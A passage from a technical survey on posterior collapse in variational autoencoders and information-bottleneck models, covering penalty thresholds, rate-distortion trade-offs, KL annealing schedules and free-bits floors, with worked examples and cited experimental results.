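Nonlinear models can behave differently, as the two-point example from Dai and colleagues showed. Rare inputs are a more natural example. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (Kalinin, 2026) analyzes data that fall into distinct classes, with a decoder that makes the best possible guess from each code. As the penalty falls, the channel starts to separate two equally common classes at the same threshold as in the linear case, and the separation grows gradually. When one class is rarer, separating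 them can have a lower loss than the collapsed solution even while that solution is still stable.

An empty channel can be stable even when its loss is more than twice that of a channel that carries information. Suppose x is 0 in 99% of cases and 10 in the other 1%, so its variance is 0.99. With σ² = 1 and β = 2, the penalty is twice the linear threshold, and the empty channel is stable with a loss of 0.50 nats. Now let the encoder send a draw from the prior when x is 0, and a draw from a bell curve with mean 4 and standard deviation 0.5 when x is 10. The rate is zero for the common input and 8.3 nats for the rare one, or 0.083 nats on average, which adds 0.17 nats to the loss. A nonlinear decoder can recognize most of the rare codes, leaving about 0.05 nats of distortion, for a total loss of 0.21 nats.

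So a designer who sets the weight above the linear threshold can't be sure that the channel is empty, because sending information about rare and extreme inputs may still be worth the penalty. Li and colleagues' experiments don't rule this out, because networks with random starting weights begin close to the collapsed solution and would probably stay there once it is stable, even if a better solution exists elsewhere.

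The change may also be less gradual in nonlinear models. *Taming VAEs* (2018) reports that with very flexible decoders, neighboring clusters of data merge as the weight rises, in a way that resembles sudden transitions in physics. It also notes that this connection needs more analysis.

### Learning the decoder noise moves the threshold

So far σ² has been fixed, but many models learn it. In the linear model of Lucas and colleagues, learning σ² makes collapse unstable. With β = 1, the best σ² is the average variance of the directions that the channel leaves out. In the three-direction example, an empty channel leaves out all three, so the best σ² is (4 + 1 + 0.25)/3 = 1.75. The largest variance, 4, is above this threshold, so the model can lower its loss by using the channel. The same holds whenever the variances are not all equal, because the largest is then above the average.

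At other weights, learning the noise can create problems of its own. Wang and Ziyin work out the general case. For the same three variances and a three-dimensional channel, their formulas give the following results:

| Penalty weight β | Result with learned noise |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | The noise shrinks to zero and the rate grows without limit |
| Between 1 and 1.33 | The channel keeps two directions |
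| 1.33 to 2.29 | The channel keeps one direction |
| 2.29 and above | The channel is empty |

Below a weight of 1, the model moves toward the full-copy extreme. Once all three directions are in use, halving the noise variance lowers the distortion by 1.04 nats and raises the rate by 1.04 nats. Each nat of rate adds less than one nat to the loss at these weights, so every further halving lowers the loss. With the noise fixed at 1, the three thresholds were 0.25, 1 and 4, a sixteenfold range. With learned noise, the whole change from unlimited information to none happens between 1 and 2.29, which leaves the designer much less room for error.

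Wang and Ziyin add that a small weight causes no such runaway when the channel has fewer dimensions than the data, because some error always remains. They also disagree with Lucas and colleagues about whether learned noise is a remedy. If all directions have equal variance, even a standard autoencoder with β = 1 and learned noise can collapse completely. To rule out complete collapse for every dataset, the model must learn the noise and the weight must stay below 1.

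In deep networks, the results depend on where training starts. Lucas and colleagues trained networks with 200 channel dimensions on handwritten digits and counted a dimension as collapsed if its rate was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of inputs.

| Noise variance at the start | Collapsed, noise fixed | Collapsed, noise learned | Learned noise at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 74% | 1.32 |
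| 1 | 27% | 48% | 1.18 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 29% | 1.19 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 23% | 1.19 |

With fixed noise, more noise led to more collapse, as the linear theory predicts. With learned noise, the last three models ended at almost the same noise level but had quite different numbers of collapsed dimensions. The linear theory does not explain this difference, and Lucas and colleagues suspect local optima. Among the models with learned noise, the one whose noise started at 1 scored best on the training objective with nearly half of its dimensions unused, so less collapse did not always mean a better score.

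### More data does not help above the threshold

With most penalties on a network's weights, a designer who sets the penalty too high can compensate with more data. The penalty enters the loss once, while the error adds up over all the examples, so the penalty matters less as the dataset grows. A rate penalty is added to the loss for every example, so more data doesn't reduce its influence.

Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs*, studied a linear model. Their data contain one signal direction of strength ρ, with background noise of strength η in every direction, so the variance along the signal is ρ + η. With the decoder noise set to 1 and unlimited data, the channel collapses when β ≥ ρ + η, which agrees with Hirn's threshold.

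Their main addition is an analysis of what happens with limited data. At low weights, the model starts to recover the signal once the number of examples exceeds the number of data dimensions. At higher weights it needs more examples before it learns anything, and the number needed grows as the weight approaches the threshold. Beyond the threshold, no number of examples is enough, which they call "inevitable posterior collapse".

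The best penalty weight can be close to the weight that causes total collapse. With plenty of data, the model recovers the signal best when β equals η. Total collapse occurs only ρ above that, where ρ is the strength of the signal. In the plotted example, the best weight is 1 and collapse occurs at 2. With less data the best weight is higher, about 1.5 in the same example.

Ichikawa and Hukushima used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is usually reliable but does not prove its results. Their simulations with 5,000 data dimensions matched the predictions closely. They also trained nonlinear networks on images of digits and clothing, where the quality of the generated images followed the same pattern, but only qualitatively. The results are therefore better evidence that such networks have a threshold than evidence for any formula that locates it.

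### Collapse as useful pruning

Hirn argues that collapse is neither good nor bad in itself. An orderly series of collapses shows how many variables a dataset needs. Researchers can raise the penalty weight step by step and note when each dimension stops carrying information. This ranks the dimensions by how much they help reconstruction, so someone interpreting the model knows which to inspect first.

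Wang and Ziyin also think that partial collapse may be desirable, because it can remove noise. They compare it with building a smaller channel. A smaller channel discards only the weakest directions, while a penalty also weakens the signal in those that remain. In the example, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 removes the third direction and takes 0.80 nats from each of the other two.

I think the pruning view is right about what the penalty does, but whether the pruning is useful depends on what the decoder has to predict. When the decoder reconstructs the input, features are ranked by their contribution to squared error, so a rare or subtle feature that an overseer is looking for may be among the first removed. The ranking changes with the target. Wang and Ziyin's result also covers models that predict something other than their input, for which the relevant variance is that of the part of the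 target that a linear function of the input can explain. If the target were whether the car should stop, the traffic light would survive a much higher penalty. *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (Wu and Fischer, 2019) shows that there is still a threshold even when the target is not the input. If the prediction term has too little weight relative to compression, an empty representation becomes the global minimum.

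## Why does a penalty often select everything or nothing?

In the linear models of the previous section, the rate fell gradually to zero as the penalty weight rose. In other models, the channel is full at one weight and empty at a slightly higher one. The difference comes from how much distortion each additional nat removes. If each nat removes less than the one before, the best rate falls gradually as the weight rises. But if every nat removes the same amount, the best rate is the channel's maximum when that amount is above the penalty weight, and zero when it is below.

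### The rate-distortion diagram

Alemi and colleagues plot every model as a point, with its rate R on the horizontal axis and its distortion D on the vertical axis. If H is the entropy of the data, two bounds always hold:

H − D ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ R

The rate is an upper bound on the information because it equals the information plus a mismatch that cannot be negative. The lower bound is the data's entropy H minus the distortion. A perfect decoder has an average distortion of H − I(X;Z) nats, which is the uncertainty about the input that remains once the code is known. A decoder with the wrong probabilities has a higher distortion, by the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and its own. If the data have an entropy of 100 nats, and a model has a distortion of 70 and a rate of 40, the channel carries between 30 and 40 nats.

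Together, the bounds give D + R ≥ H, so no model can lie below the line from (R = 0, D = H) to (R = H, D = 0). The first endpoint is the zero-rate extreme with a decoder that models the data perfectly, and the second is the full-copy extreme. A model lies on the line only if its reference distribution equals the average code and its decoder gives the correct probabilities for every code. A worse reference distribution increases R, and a worse decoder increases D.

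In *Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise*, Brekelmans, Moyer and colleagues (2019) removed the need for the reference. Their encoder adds noise built from its own outputs on other inputs, so the noise has the same distribution as the code, and a simple formula gives the exact information. On handwritten digits, this model had a distortion of 62.4 nats at a rate of 26.4, while a standard variational autoencoder had a distortion of 63.6 at a rate of 26.2. The standard model's sum of rate and distortion was therefore one nat higher. Part of the gain may come from the more flexible noise rather than the exact rate.

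### A penalty selects a slope

The frontier is the lowest distortion that a given kind of model can reach at each rate. With the loss D + βR, sending one more nat adds β to the loss and subtracts the distortion that nat removes. These two amounts are equal at the best point, so a penalty weight of β selects the point on the frontier where distortion falls by β nats per nat of rate.

In the linear model, a direction with variance 4 and decoder noise of 1 has the frontier D = 2e^(−2R), leaving out a constant. This curve falls by 4 nats per nat of rate at R = 0, by 1 at R = 0.69 and by 0.5 at R = 1.04. The earlier formula gave the same rates for penalty weights of 4, 1 and 0.5.

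Researchers often vary the penalty weight to move along a curve like this. *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents* (2026), for example, traces a frontier by training the same model with different penalty weights. In *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal*, Domb (2026) derives the slope rule for the information bottleneck and notes that in practice β sets the desired trade-off.

On a straight stretch, the slope rule does not single out a point. Take the ideal line with H = 100 nats, where D = 100 − R:

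| Penalty weight β | Loss at R = 0 | Loss at R = 50 | Loss at R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 99.5 | 99 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.01 | 100 | 100.5 | 101 |

Moving the weight from 0.99 to 1.01 drops the best rate from 100 nats to zero. At a weight of exactly 1, the standard choice, every rate gives the same loss, so a model that ignores its code has the same loss as one that copies the whole input into it.

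The frontier of the linear model bends because its decoder is restricted to guesses with a fixed amount of noise. More flexible networks come closer to the straight line, at least at low rates. The lowest total loss that Alemi and colleagues reached on handwritten digits was 80.2 nats, at a rate of zero. A powerful enough model could therefore reach every point on the line from there to zero distortion. Four runs of one architecture, with an autoregressive decoder, show how far real networks were from doing so:

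| Penalty weight β | Rate | Distortion | Distortion removed per nat added since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 1.05 |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | 0.09 |

The first few nats each removed about one nat of distortion, so lowering the weight slightly, from 1.10 to 1.0, brought the channel into use. At higher rates, each additional nat removed less distortion, which gave the weight more control over the rate. But the returns diminished partly because the models were far from ideal. At a rate of 156 nats, the total loss was twice the lowest one.

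### A channel that should carry half a nat

Alemi and colleagues also built a small test in which they knew how much information the channel should carry. A hidden coin lands on one side 70% of the time, and the result selects one of two bell curves. The observation is a draw from that curve, rounded to one of 30 values. They set the noise so that an observation carries 0.5 nats about the coin, whose entropy is 0.61 nats. The channel had 30 possible symbols, and the model was flexible enough to reach either extreme.

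With the standard loss, the rate was 0.0002 nats. Training the same model on the loss D + |0.5 − R|, which penalizes any departure from a rate of 0.5, gave a rate of 0.4999. Both models reproduced the distribution of observations almost perfectly. The model with the target rate had two clusters of codes, with about 70% and 30% of the probability, which matched the two outcomes of the coin flip, while the standard model had only one cluster. Dozens of random starting points gave essentially the same results.

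A lower penalty weight would not have solved the problem, because this model can reach the straight line. At any weight below 1, the best channel would carry the whole observation instead of the coin.

The experiment is good evidence that two models can fit the data equally well while their channels carry very different amounts of information, but weaker evidence that a target rate recovers the right content. Alemi and colleagues calculated the target from the process that generated the data, which a designer normally doesn't know, although they think reasonable targets are not hard to guess. An encoder that sent the exact observation some of the time and an empty symbol otherwise could also carry 0.5 nats, and with a matching decoder it would have the same loss. The restricted form of their encoder probably favored the two clusters.

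The target also does not single out one rate. On the straight line, each nat above 0.5 removes one nat of distortion and adds one nat of penalty, so all rates from 0.5 upward have the same loss. Doubling the weight on the gap would remove this tie.

### When the input determines the answer

The same straight line appears when the channel has to predict a label. Kolchinsky and colleagues study targets that the input completely determines, so Y = f(X). They plot the information the channel carries about the target, I(Z;Y), against the information it carries about the input, I(X;Z). I(Z;Y) can't exceed I(X;Z), because all the channel's information about the target comes from the input. I(Z;Y) also can't exceed H(Y), the entropy of the target.

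When the input determines the label, the best channels carry as much information about the label as about the input, up to the label's entropy, H(Y). For example, an encoder can work out the label and send it with probability α, and otherwise send a blank. Everything this channel carries about the input is information about the label, so the two quantities are equal. Raising α from 0 to 1 raises both continuously from zero to H(Y). Prediction therefore improves one for one with information until the channel carries the whole label, after which it can't improve.

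The bottleneck objective, I(Z;Y) − β × I(X;Z), then has these solutions:

- **β between 0 and 1.** The objective is at most (1 − β) × H(Y). Sending the exact label reaches this maximum, so it is the best solution at every weight in the range.
- **β = 1.** Every mixture of labels and blanks scores zero, which is the maximum.
- **β above 1.** No channel can score above zero, and only an empty channel reaches zero.

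Without a penalty, any channel that carries the whole label is optimal, including one that copies the entire input. An autoencoder's target is its input, so its frontier is also straight when nothing restricts the decoder.

*Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* (Armstrong, 2026) explains why the best channel carries only the label. Averaging any encoder's behavior over all the inputs that share a label produces a new encoder that predicts the label just as well. The new encoder has less information about the input, and the reduction is exactly the information that the original encoder used to tell apart inputs with the same label. The information it still has about the input therefore equals its information about the label.

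Many classification datasets meet the condition. If each image appears only once, with one label, the input determines the label throughout the training data, even if people would disagree about how to label some images.

Kolchinsky and colleagues tested the theory by training a network to classify handwritten digits through a noisy channel of two numbers. They trained it 20 times at each penalty weight and kept the best run. Only three outcomes appeared. Without a penalty, the channel carried about 8 nats. With a small penalty, it carried 2.3 nats, the entropy of ten equally common digits, and the codes formed ten compact clusters. With a larger penalty, it carried nothing.

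The jump to an empty channel came at a weight of about 0.45, not at 1 as the theory predicts. Kolchinsky and colleagues attribute this to practical details of training. A weight well below the theoretical threshold may therefore still empty the channel. *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard* (2026) proves that, for every fixed rational weight between 0 and 1, no fast algorithm can find the best channel in all bottleneck problems unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

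### How noisy labels change the picture

A little noise in the labels makes almost no difference. Kolchinsky and colleagues prove that the best channel then carries at most γ/(1 − β) nats less than the full answer and at most γ/β nats more, where

γ = 3ε ln(1/ε) + 5ε ln(number of classes)

and ε is twice the share of labels that break the rule. With ten classes and one such label in 2,000, γ is 0.032 nats. At β = 0.5, the best channel carries within 0.064 nats of the full 2.3. A designer who wanted a clearly different amount would have to set the weight very close to 0 or 1. The guarantee weakens quickly, though. With one label in 100 breaking the rule, the margin grows to 0.93 nats.

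Heavier label noise bends the frontier, because the first bits about the input then add more to prediction than later ones. It also lowers β, the weight on the penalty, at which the channel stops carrying information. In their 2019 paper on learnability, Wu, Fischer, Chuang and Tegmark trained networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s after flipping 20% of the labels. They weighted the prediction term instead of the penalty, and the networks learned nothing when that weight was below 3.25, which is equivalent to β above 0.31. Their formula implies that learning is possible up to at least β = 0.36 if the two digits are equally common. With very noisy labels, the threshold for β in their experiments could be as low as 0.002.

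With more classes, there can be several jumps. Wu and Fischer (2020), in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, used photographs from ten classes and again made 20% of the labels noisy. As the penalty weakened, accuracy rose in steps. Their theory ties each step to the network starting to distinguish new classes, and they conjecture that there are always fewer steps than classes. A designer then has some intermediate settings to choose from, but still can't adjust the channel smoothly.

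### Eight classes and a limit of 1.5 bits

Since a penalty on a deterministic task selects all or nothing, a designer might limit the average information directly. Suppose there are eight equally likely classes, so that the label carries 3 bits, and the designer sets the limit at 1.5 bits. The designer presumably hopes the encoder will send a coarser category, such as "dog" without the breed. But the encoder can also meet the limit by sending the full label half the time and a blank otherwise.

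In each of the five channels in the table, the information about the input equals the information about the label. The accuracy is for the best guess from the channel, and the last two columns give the bottleneck objective in bits.

| What the channel sends | Bits | Accuracy | Objective at β = 0.9 | Objective at β = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 12.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Full label half the time, otherwise a blank | 1.5 | 56% | 0.15 | −0.15 |
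| One of three groups of related classes, with 4, 2 and 2 members | 1.5 | 37.5% | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| One of three arbitrary groups of the same sizes | 1.5 | 37.5% | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Full label | 3 | 100% | 0.3 | −0.3 |

The three channels that carry 1.5 bits have the same objective value at every penalty weight, but they would be very different to inspect. An overseer who reads the mixed channel sees the complete answer for half of the inputs and nothing for the rest. The label-and-blank channel has the highest accuracy of the three, so a designer comparing them on accuracy would prefer it.

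One way to discourage blanks is to penalize the entropy of the code instead of its information about the input. The mixed channel then counts as 2.5 bits, because whether a blank appears adds 1 bit, while the groupings still count as 1.5. Kolchinsky and colleagues analyze this variant, known as the deterministic information bottleneck, and find that the other problems remain. Every weight between 0 and 1 still selects the full label. A grouping that puts border collies with teapots scores as well as one that puts them with golden retrievers, provided the classes are the same size.

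### Penalties that rise with the amount sent

To select an intermediate amount, Kolchinsky and colleagues penalize the square of the information. While prediction rises one for one with information, the objective is I − βI², where I is the amount sent. A small increase in I adds 1 per unit to prediction and 2βI per unit to the penalty. The first bits are therefore nearly free and later ones become steadily more expensive. The two effects balance at

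I = 1/(2β)

as long as this is no more than the entropy of the label. In the eight-class example, β = 1/3 selects 1.5 bits. The objective is then 0.75, against 0 for both the empty channel and the full label. All three of the 1.5-bit channels in the table score 0.75, so the square determines how much the channel carries but not what it carries.

Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2019), in *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian*, prove that any penalty u(I) works, including the square, if both u and its slope increase with I. The penalty then selects the amount of information at which β times the slope of u equals the slope of the frontier.

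One of their penalties is β × exp(η(I − r)), where β is the penalty's weight, r is the amount of information the designer wants, and η controls how sharply the penalty rises. On the straight stretch it selects I = r − ln(βη)/η. With r = 2 bits and η = 200, changing β from 0.001 to 10 moves the selected amount only from 2.01 to 1.96 bits, so the designer no longer has to find the right weight by trial and error.

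Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues tried this with a target of 2 bits for handwritten digits and 16 bits for a dataset of questions sorted into six types. In both cases the channel carried close to the target amount at different penalty weights. But a question's type holds at most 2.6 bits, so at least 13 of the 16 bits were not about the label. The penalty did little to remove them because it is almost zero until the channel gets very close to the target.

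The squared penalty was less exact in practice than in theory. Kolchinsky and colleagues used it on the digit classifier and found ten clusters of codes at β = 0.05, six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2.0. The formula gives 1 nat at β = 0.5, but the three clusters held eight digits, one and one, or about 0.64 nats. At β = 2.0 the formula gives 0.25 nats, but the network put all ten digits in one cluster, even though separating one digit from the other nine would have scored better than an empty channel. Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues saw similar jumps, which matched changes in the number of clusters, but they had no proof of the cause.

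The three clusters at β = 0.5 were also not a useful summary. One contained only the digit 1, another only the digit 7, and the third the other eight digits. Other runs at the same weight grouped the digits differently. Any split into groups of eight, one and one would have scored about the same, because the objective has no term for similarity between digits. Kolchinsky and colleagues conclude that a designer who wants similar classes to share a code has to add a measure of similarity to the objective.

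## Does raising the penalty gradually prevent collapse?

A more common remedy than a squared penalty is to start the penalty weight at zero and raise it to its full value during training. This lets the encoder and decoder learn to use the channel while the penalty is small. Bowman and colleagues introduced this method, KL annealing, for their text model, and developers still use it widely. Annealing can help training find a solution that uses the channel, but it doesn't change the final loss function. If an empty channel is the only stable solution under that function, the channel eventually empties anyway.

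### How the schedule works

At training step t, the model minimizes distortion + β(t) × rate. The weight β(t) goes through three phases:

1. It starts at zero, so the encoder can send as much information as it likes without a penalty.
2. It rises over a chosen number of steps, T. A linear schedule uses β(t) = min(1, t/T). A sigmoid schedule, β(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), stays near zero at first, climbs steeply around step t₀ and levels off near 1.
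3. It stays at 1 for the rest of training, which gives the standard loss.

Developers use trial and error to choose how fast to raise the penalty. A model with several kinds of code can have a separate schedule for each. *Var-JEPA* (2026), for example, has three kinds of code, each with its own linear schedule.

Some schedules also end at a different weight. *Inference-Time Refinement Closes the Synthetic-Real Gap in Tabular Diffusion* (2026) lists five schedules, one of which starts at a high weight and ends at a low one. That schedule lacks the early advantage of annealing, but its final loss penalizes information less.

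### The spike, the fall and the partial recovery

Bowman and colleagues plotted the rate over the first 50,000 training steps on the Penn Treebank, raising the penalty weight on a sigmoid schedule. The rate often spiked early, fell sharply as the weight rose, and then slowly climbed partway back before settling.

The spike occurs because information adds almost nothing to the loss while the weight is near zero. As the weight rises, the encoder has to widen its distributions and move them toward the prior. Sending information now increases the total loss if it reduces distortion by less than its penalty. Bowman and colleagues attribute the recovery to the model learning to condense more information into the code.

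The recovery depends on the decoder still using the code when the rate is at its lowest. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes a related model for solving visual puzzles, in which parts of the code were never used again after their rate fell to zero.

### Why a low weight helps early in training

The toy model from the earlier sections shows what a schedule can and can't do. The encoder sends z = ax + noise, and the decoder guesses wz. Let x have a variance of 2, and let the channel noise and the decoder noise each have a variance of 1. The penalty then empties the channel at weights of 2 and above. While a and w are both small, gradient descent changes them at these rates:

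da/dt = 2w − 2βa

dw/dt = 2a − w

The first term in each equation makes one weight grow in proportion to the other. The second terms shrink them: the penalty shrinks a, and the channel noise shrinks w. After a short time, both grow or shrink exponentially at a single rate, which depends on β:

| Penalty weight β | Growth rate of a weak signal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.56 |
| 1.9 | 0.04 |
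| 2.1 | −0.04 |

A weak signal grows almost three times as fast with no penalty as with a penalty weight of 1, so starting with a low weight shortens the early phase, when the channel carries almost nothing. At a weight of 2.1, the signal shrinks even if an earlier phase with a low weight made it strong. But this weight is near the threshold, so the decline is slow. A weak signal takes about 26 units of time to fall by a factor of e, while with no penalty it grows by the same factor in 0.64 units. A developer who stops training during the decline may therefore wrongly conclude that raising the penalty gradually prevented collapse.

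In *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE*, Ichikawa and Hukushima analyze the whole course of training for a linear model with many input dimensions. When the signal and the background noise both have a strength of 1, the threshold is again 2. With a constant penalty weight, the error stays on a plateau before it falls. The plateau gets longer as the weight increases, and above a weight of 2 the error never falls.

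The paper then raises the weight from 0 to 1 with the schedule β(t) = tanh(γt), where γ sets the speed. The model ends in the same state as with a constant weight of 1. A well-chosen γ gets it there sooner, and a very slow schedule delays it. In an example with a learning rate of 1, the final approach to that state is slower than with a constant weight if γ is 0.19 or less. Above that value, the final approach is exactly as fast as with a constant weight, so any time saved must come from earlier in training. The analysis assumes that the model sees each example only once, which is rarely true in practice.

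### When a schedule can change the result

The linear model has only one stable level of recovery at each weight, so a schedule can only change how quickly training reaches it. Nonlinear models can have several stable solutions, so the schedule can determine which one training finds. A solution that uses the channel can be stable without having the lowest loss. On the Yahoo texts, He and colleagues found a solution that kept using the channel after they returned to ordinary training, although its loss was higher than that of an empty channel.

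*Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (2026) studies which solution a model reaches in a different problem. The model has to match a distribution with several clusters, and in a poor solution it covers only some of them. Annealing here means that the target distribution starts out smoothed and gradually sharpens. If it starts smooth enough, the probability of missing a cluster depends almost entirely on how fast the target sharpens. A suitable schedule makes the poor solution less likely but doesn't rule it out.

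### Repeating the schedule

Fu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Annealing Schedule*, proposed raising the weight several times. Like Bowman and colleagues, they trace collapse to the decoder learning to rely on the previous words while the code is still mostly noise. A single rise helps, but while the weight is near zero, the encoder tends to map each input to nearly a single point instead of a spread-out distribution, so the decoder first learns from codes unlike those it will receive later. Repeating the rise gives the decoder another chance to learn from the code after the encoder has adapted to the full penalty.

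The default schedule splits training into four cycles. In each one, the weight rises from 0 to 1 during the first half and stays at 1 during the second. With 40,000 training steps, the weight reaches 1 after 5,000 steps, stays there until step 10,000, and then drops back to 0 for the next cycle.

On the Penn Treebank, they compared one rise with four cycles, using maximum weights of 1 and 0.5. The average losses per sentence, in nats, were:

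| Schedule | Distortion | Rate | Distortion + rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rise to 1 | 101.73 | 0.91 | 102.63 |
| Four cycles up to 1 | 100.51 | 1.96 | 102.46 |
| One rise to 0.5 | 97.36 | 9.61 | 106.96 |
| Four cycles up to 0.5 | 95.22 | 9.48 | 104.70 |

With a maximum weight of 1, the cycles doubled the rate and slightly lowered the total loss, and they added almost no computing time. A method that refines each code separately reached a rate of 1.80 with a single rise in the weight, but took 472 seconds per pass through the data instead of 30. Halving the maximum weight increased the rate much more than adding cycles did, but made the total loss clearly worse.

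Part of the cyclical model's gain may come from when training stopped. The model whose weight rose only once spent 30 of its 40 passes at full weight. With the default settings, the cyclical model had spent only about five passes at full weight since its last restart, so it had less time to collapse again.

Fu and colleagues also tried cycling the learning rate, and found that the cycles in the penalty weight raised the channel's rate. With a cyclical learning rate in both cases, raising the weight in four cycles gave a rate of 1.90 and raising it once gave 0.75, but the total losses were 102.51 and 102.49. Each extra nat of rate removed almost one nat of distortion. This is the straight stretch of the frontier from the previous section, where the total loss at a weight of 1 is nearly the same for different rates, so the schedule can have a large effect on the channel.

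The effect was larger in a model that generates replies in telephone conversations. Raising the penalty in four cycles gave a rate of 4.10 nats, compared with 0.27 when the penalty was raised only once. After a remark about choosing a college, all five replies from the model trained with a single rise were "i'm not sure" or a close variant, while the cyclical model gave more varied replies.

These gains don't carry over to every dataset. Long and colleagues tried the cyclical schedule on the Yahoo and Yelp texts and got rates of 0.0 and 0.4 nats, compared with 0.0 and 0.3 for their ordinary model. The schedule probably failed to reach a better solution on Yelp, where He and colleagues had used extra encoder updates to get a higher rate and a lower loss than ordinary training.

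### Channels that empty after annealing

Lucas and colleagues found that the channel typically collapses again once the penalty weight β reaches 1 and ordinary training resumes. A possible explanation comes from the linear theory, in which a direction stays in the channel only if its variance is above βσ², where σ² is the decoder noise. If σ² is fixed, the threshold at the end of training is the same whatever the schedule. When the model learns σ² instead, good reconstructions early in training can lower both σ² and the threshold.

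*Neighbor Embedding Variational Autoencoder* (2021) cites another finding by Lucas and colleagues, that different annealing schedules end at different values of the training objective. This supports the view that some collapsed models are stuck in poor local optima, because the final losses should match if every schedule led to the same solution.

Weakening the decoder can keep the channel in use because it changes which solutions are worthwhile. When Bowman and colleagues trained on a large collection of books and let the decoder see all previous words, the code carried very little information. With the other settings unchanged, hiding more words raised the rate but made the overall loss somewhat worse.

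Another option is to stop training early. In *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation*, Shen (2022) trained models to reply in everyday conversations, raising the penalty weight to 1 over the first 12,000 steps. Shen reports a rate of 4.9 nats but notes that annealing "needs early stop", because otherwise the rate vanishes once the weight reaches 1. The 4.9 nats is therefore the rate partway through training.

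Shen argues that the rate vanishes because an empty channel is the best solution, since real posteriors for text are too complicated for a simple encoder to match. This explanation doesn't fit the results very well, because the early-stopped model had a loss of 225.0 nats, lower than the 229.1 of a comparable model without a code. If continued training then emptied the channel, it may have moved the model away from a better solution, at least on test data.

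In *Stochastic Wasserstein Autoencoder for Probabilistic Sentence Generation*, Bahuleyan, Mou and colleagues (2018) kept training but stopped raising β when the weighted penalty, β × rate, peaked. Five random codes produced five different sentences with annealing but only two without it, one about a man playing a guitar and one about a man playing with a dog.

In the linear formula, a single direction with variance λ has a rate of ½ ln(λ/βσ²), so β × rate peaks at β = λ/(eσ²). That is about 37% of the weight at which the direction collapses, and the rate there is half a nat. If the weight rises slowly enough for training to keep up, this stopping rule ends the increase well before collapse. It does this by ending with a weaker penalty, and a designer could in principle reach the same end state by using that weight from the start.

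### Recent results

Reports from 2025 and 2026 often describe annealing as a way to prevent collapse, and *Var-JEPA* does so without qualification. The experimental results are consistent with the narrower claim that annealing helps when a solution that uses the channel exists.

The clearest success comes from a model that detects abnormal heart recordings. *An Attention-Augmented VAE-BiLSTM Framework for Anomaly Detection in 12-Lead ECG Signals* (2025) reports that the channel collapsed in early experiments. The developers then kept the penalty low for the first ten passes through the data and raised it in repeated ten-pass cycles, after which every dimension of the code stayed in use. This shows that training could find a usable solution, as in Fu and colleagues' experiments.

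*GENSR* (2026) describes a model that searches for equations to fit data. The penalty's weight rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of training, and the rate then settles at a stable level above zero. The paper attributes this partly to the prior, which keeps changing during training and so may be harder for the encoder to match. It also shows that the encoder's distributions differ from the prior's, as evidence that the channel works. This evidence is limited, because a mismatch with the prior can keep the rate above zero even if the code carries no information about the input.

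*Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (2026) trained an autoencoder on only 100 examples, keeping the penalty weight at zero for the first 2,000 passes and then switching the penalty on abruptly. This avoided collapse in the chosen model, but a version with 32 code dimensions still produced nearly identical outputs at a penalty weight of just 0.01. The paper attributes the problem to the small dataset and states that collapse does not occur on large ones. Small samples can contribute to collapse by making the gradients noisy, but more data doesn't always prevent it. Above the threshold in Ichikawa and Hukushima's linear model, the channel stays empty even with unlimited data.

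## Can a floor, a target or a hard cap hold the channel at a chosen rate?

A schedule leaves the final loss unchanged, so it can't determine how much information the channel carries once training is over. Other methods try to control that amount directly. Some change the loss so that it no longer rewards lowering the rate below a floor, or adjust the penalty weight until the rate reaches a target. Others build the limit into the model so that training can't remove it.

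### Free bits

Kingma, Salimans and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow*, proposed a floor called free bits. They divide the channel's dimensions into groups and minimize

loss = distortion + Σ max(f, rate of group j)

where f is the floor in nats and each rate is an average over the current batch of examples. A group below the floor adds f to the loss anyway, so it can send more information, up to f, without raising the penalty. Take data with an entropy of 100 nats, a perfect decoder, a single group with a floor of 5 nats, and no mismatch between the average code and the prior:

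| Information sent | Distortion | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5 | 105 |
| 3 | 97 | 5 | 102 |
| 5 | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Under the standard loss, all four rows would tie at 100. With the floor, the empty channel is the worst. Rates above the floor still tie, so free bits sets a minimum rate, not a target.

Kingma and colleagues tried floors from 0.125 to 8 nats per group on CIFAR-10. Floors of up to 2 nats improved the score by more than 0.1, and their best model reached 3.11 bits per dimension. The loss function also stays the same throughout training, so there is no schedule to tune.

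The floor encourages a minimum rate but doesn't guarantee it. Below the floor the penalty has no gradient, so only the distortion term can bring information into the channel. If the decoder has already stopped responding to the code, the distortion term provides no gradient either, and the rate can stay below the floor. The penalty's gradient also jumps from zero to full strength at the floor. *Preventing posterior collapse with δ-VAEs* (Razavi, van den Oord and colleagues, 2019) found free bits hard to train and sensitive to its settings. Because each group has its own floor, the free allowance of a group with nothing useful to send can't be used by another group.

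### A floor built into the distributions

Razavi and colleagues keep the standard loss but choose encoder and prior distributions that can never be equal. The KL divergence between them then has a positive minimum δ, which they call the committed rate.

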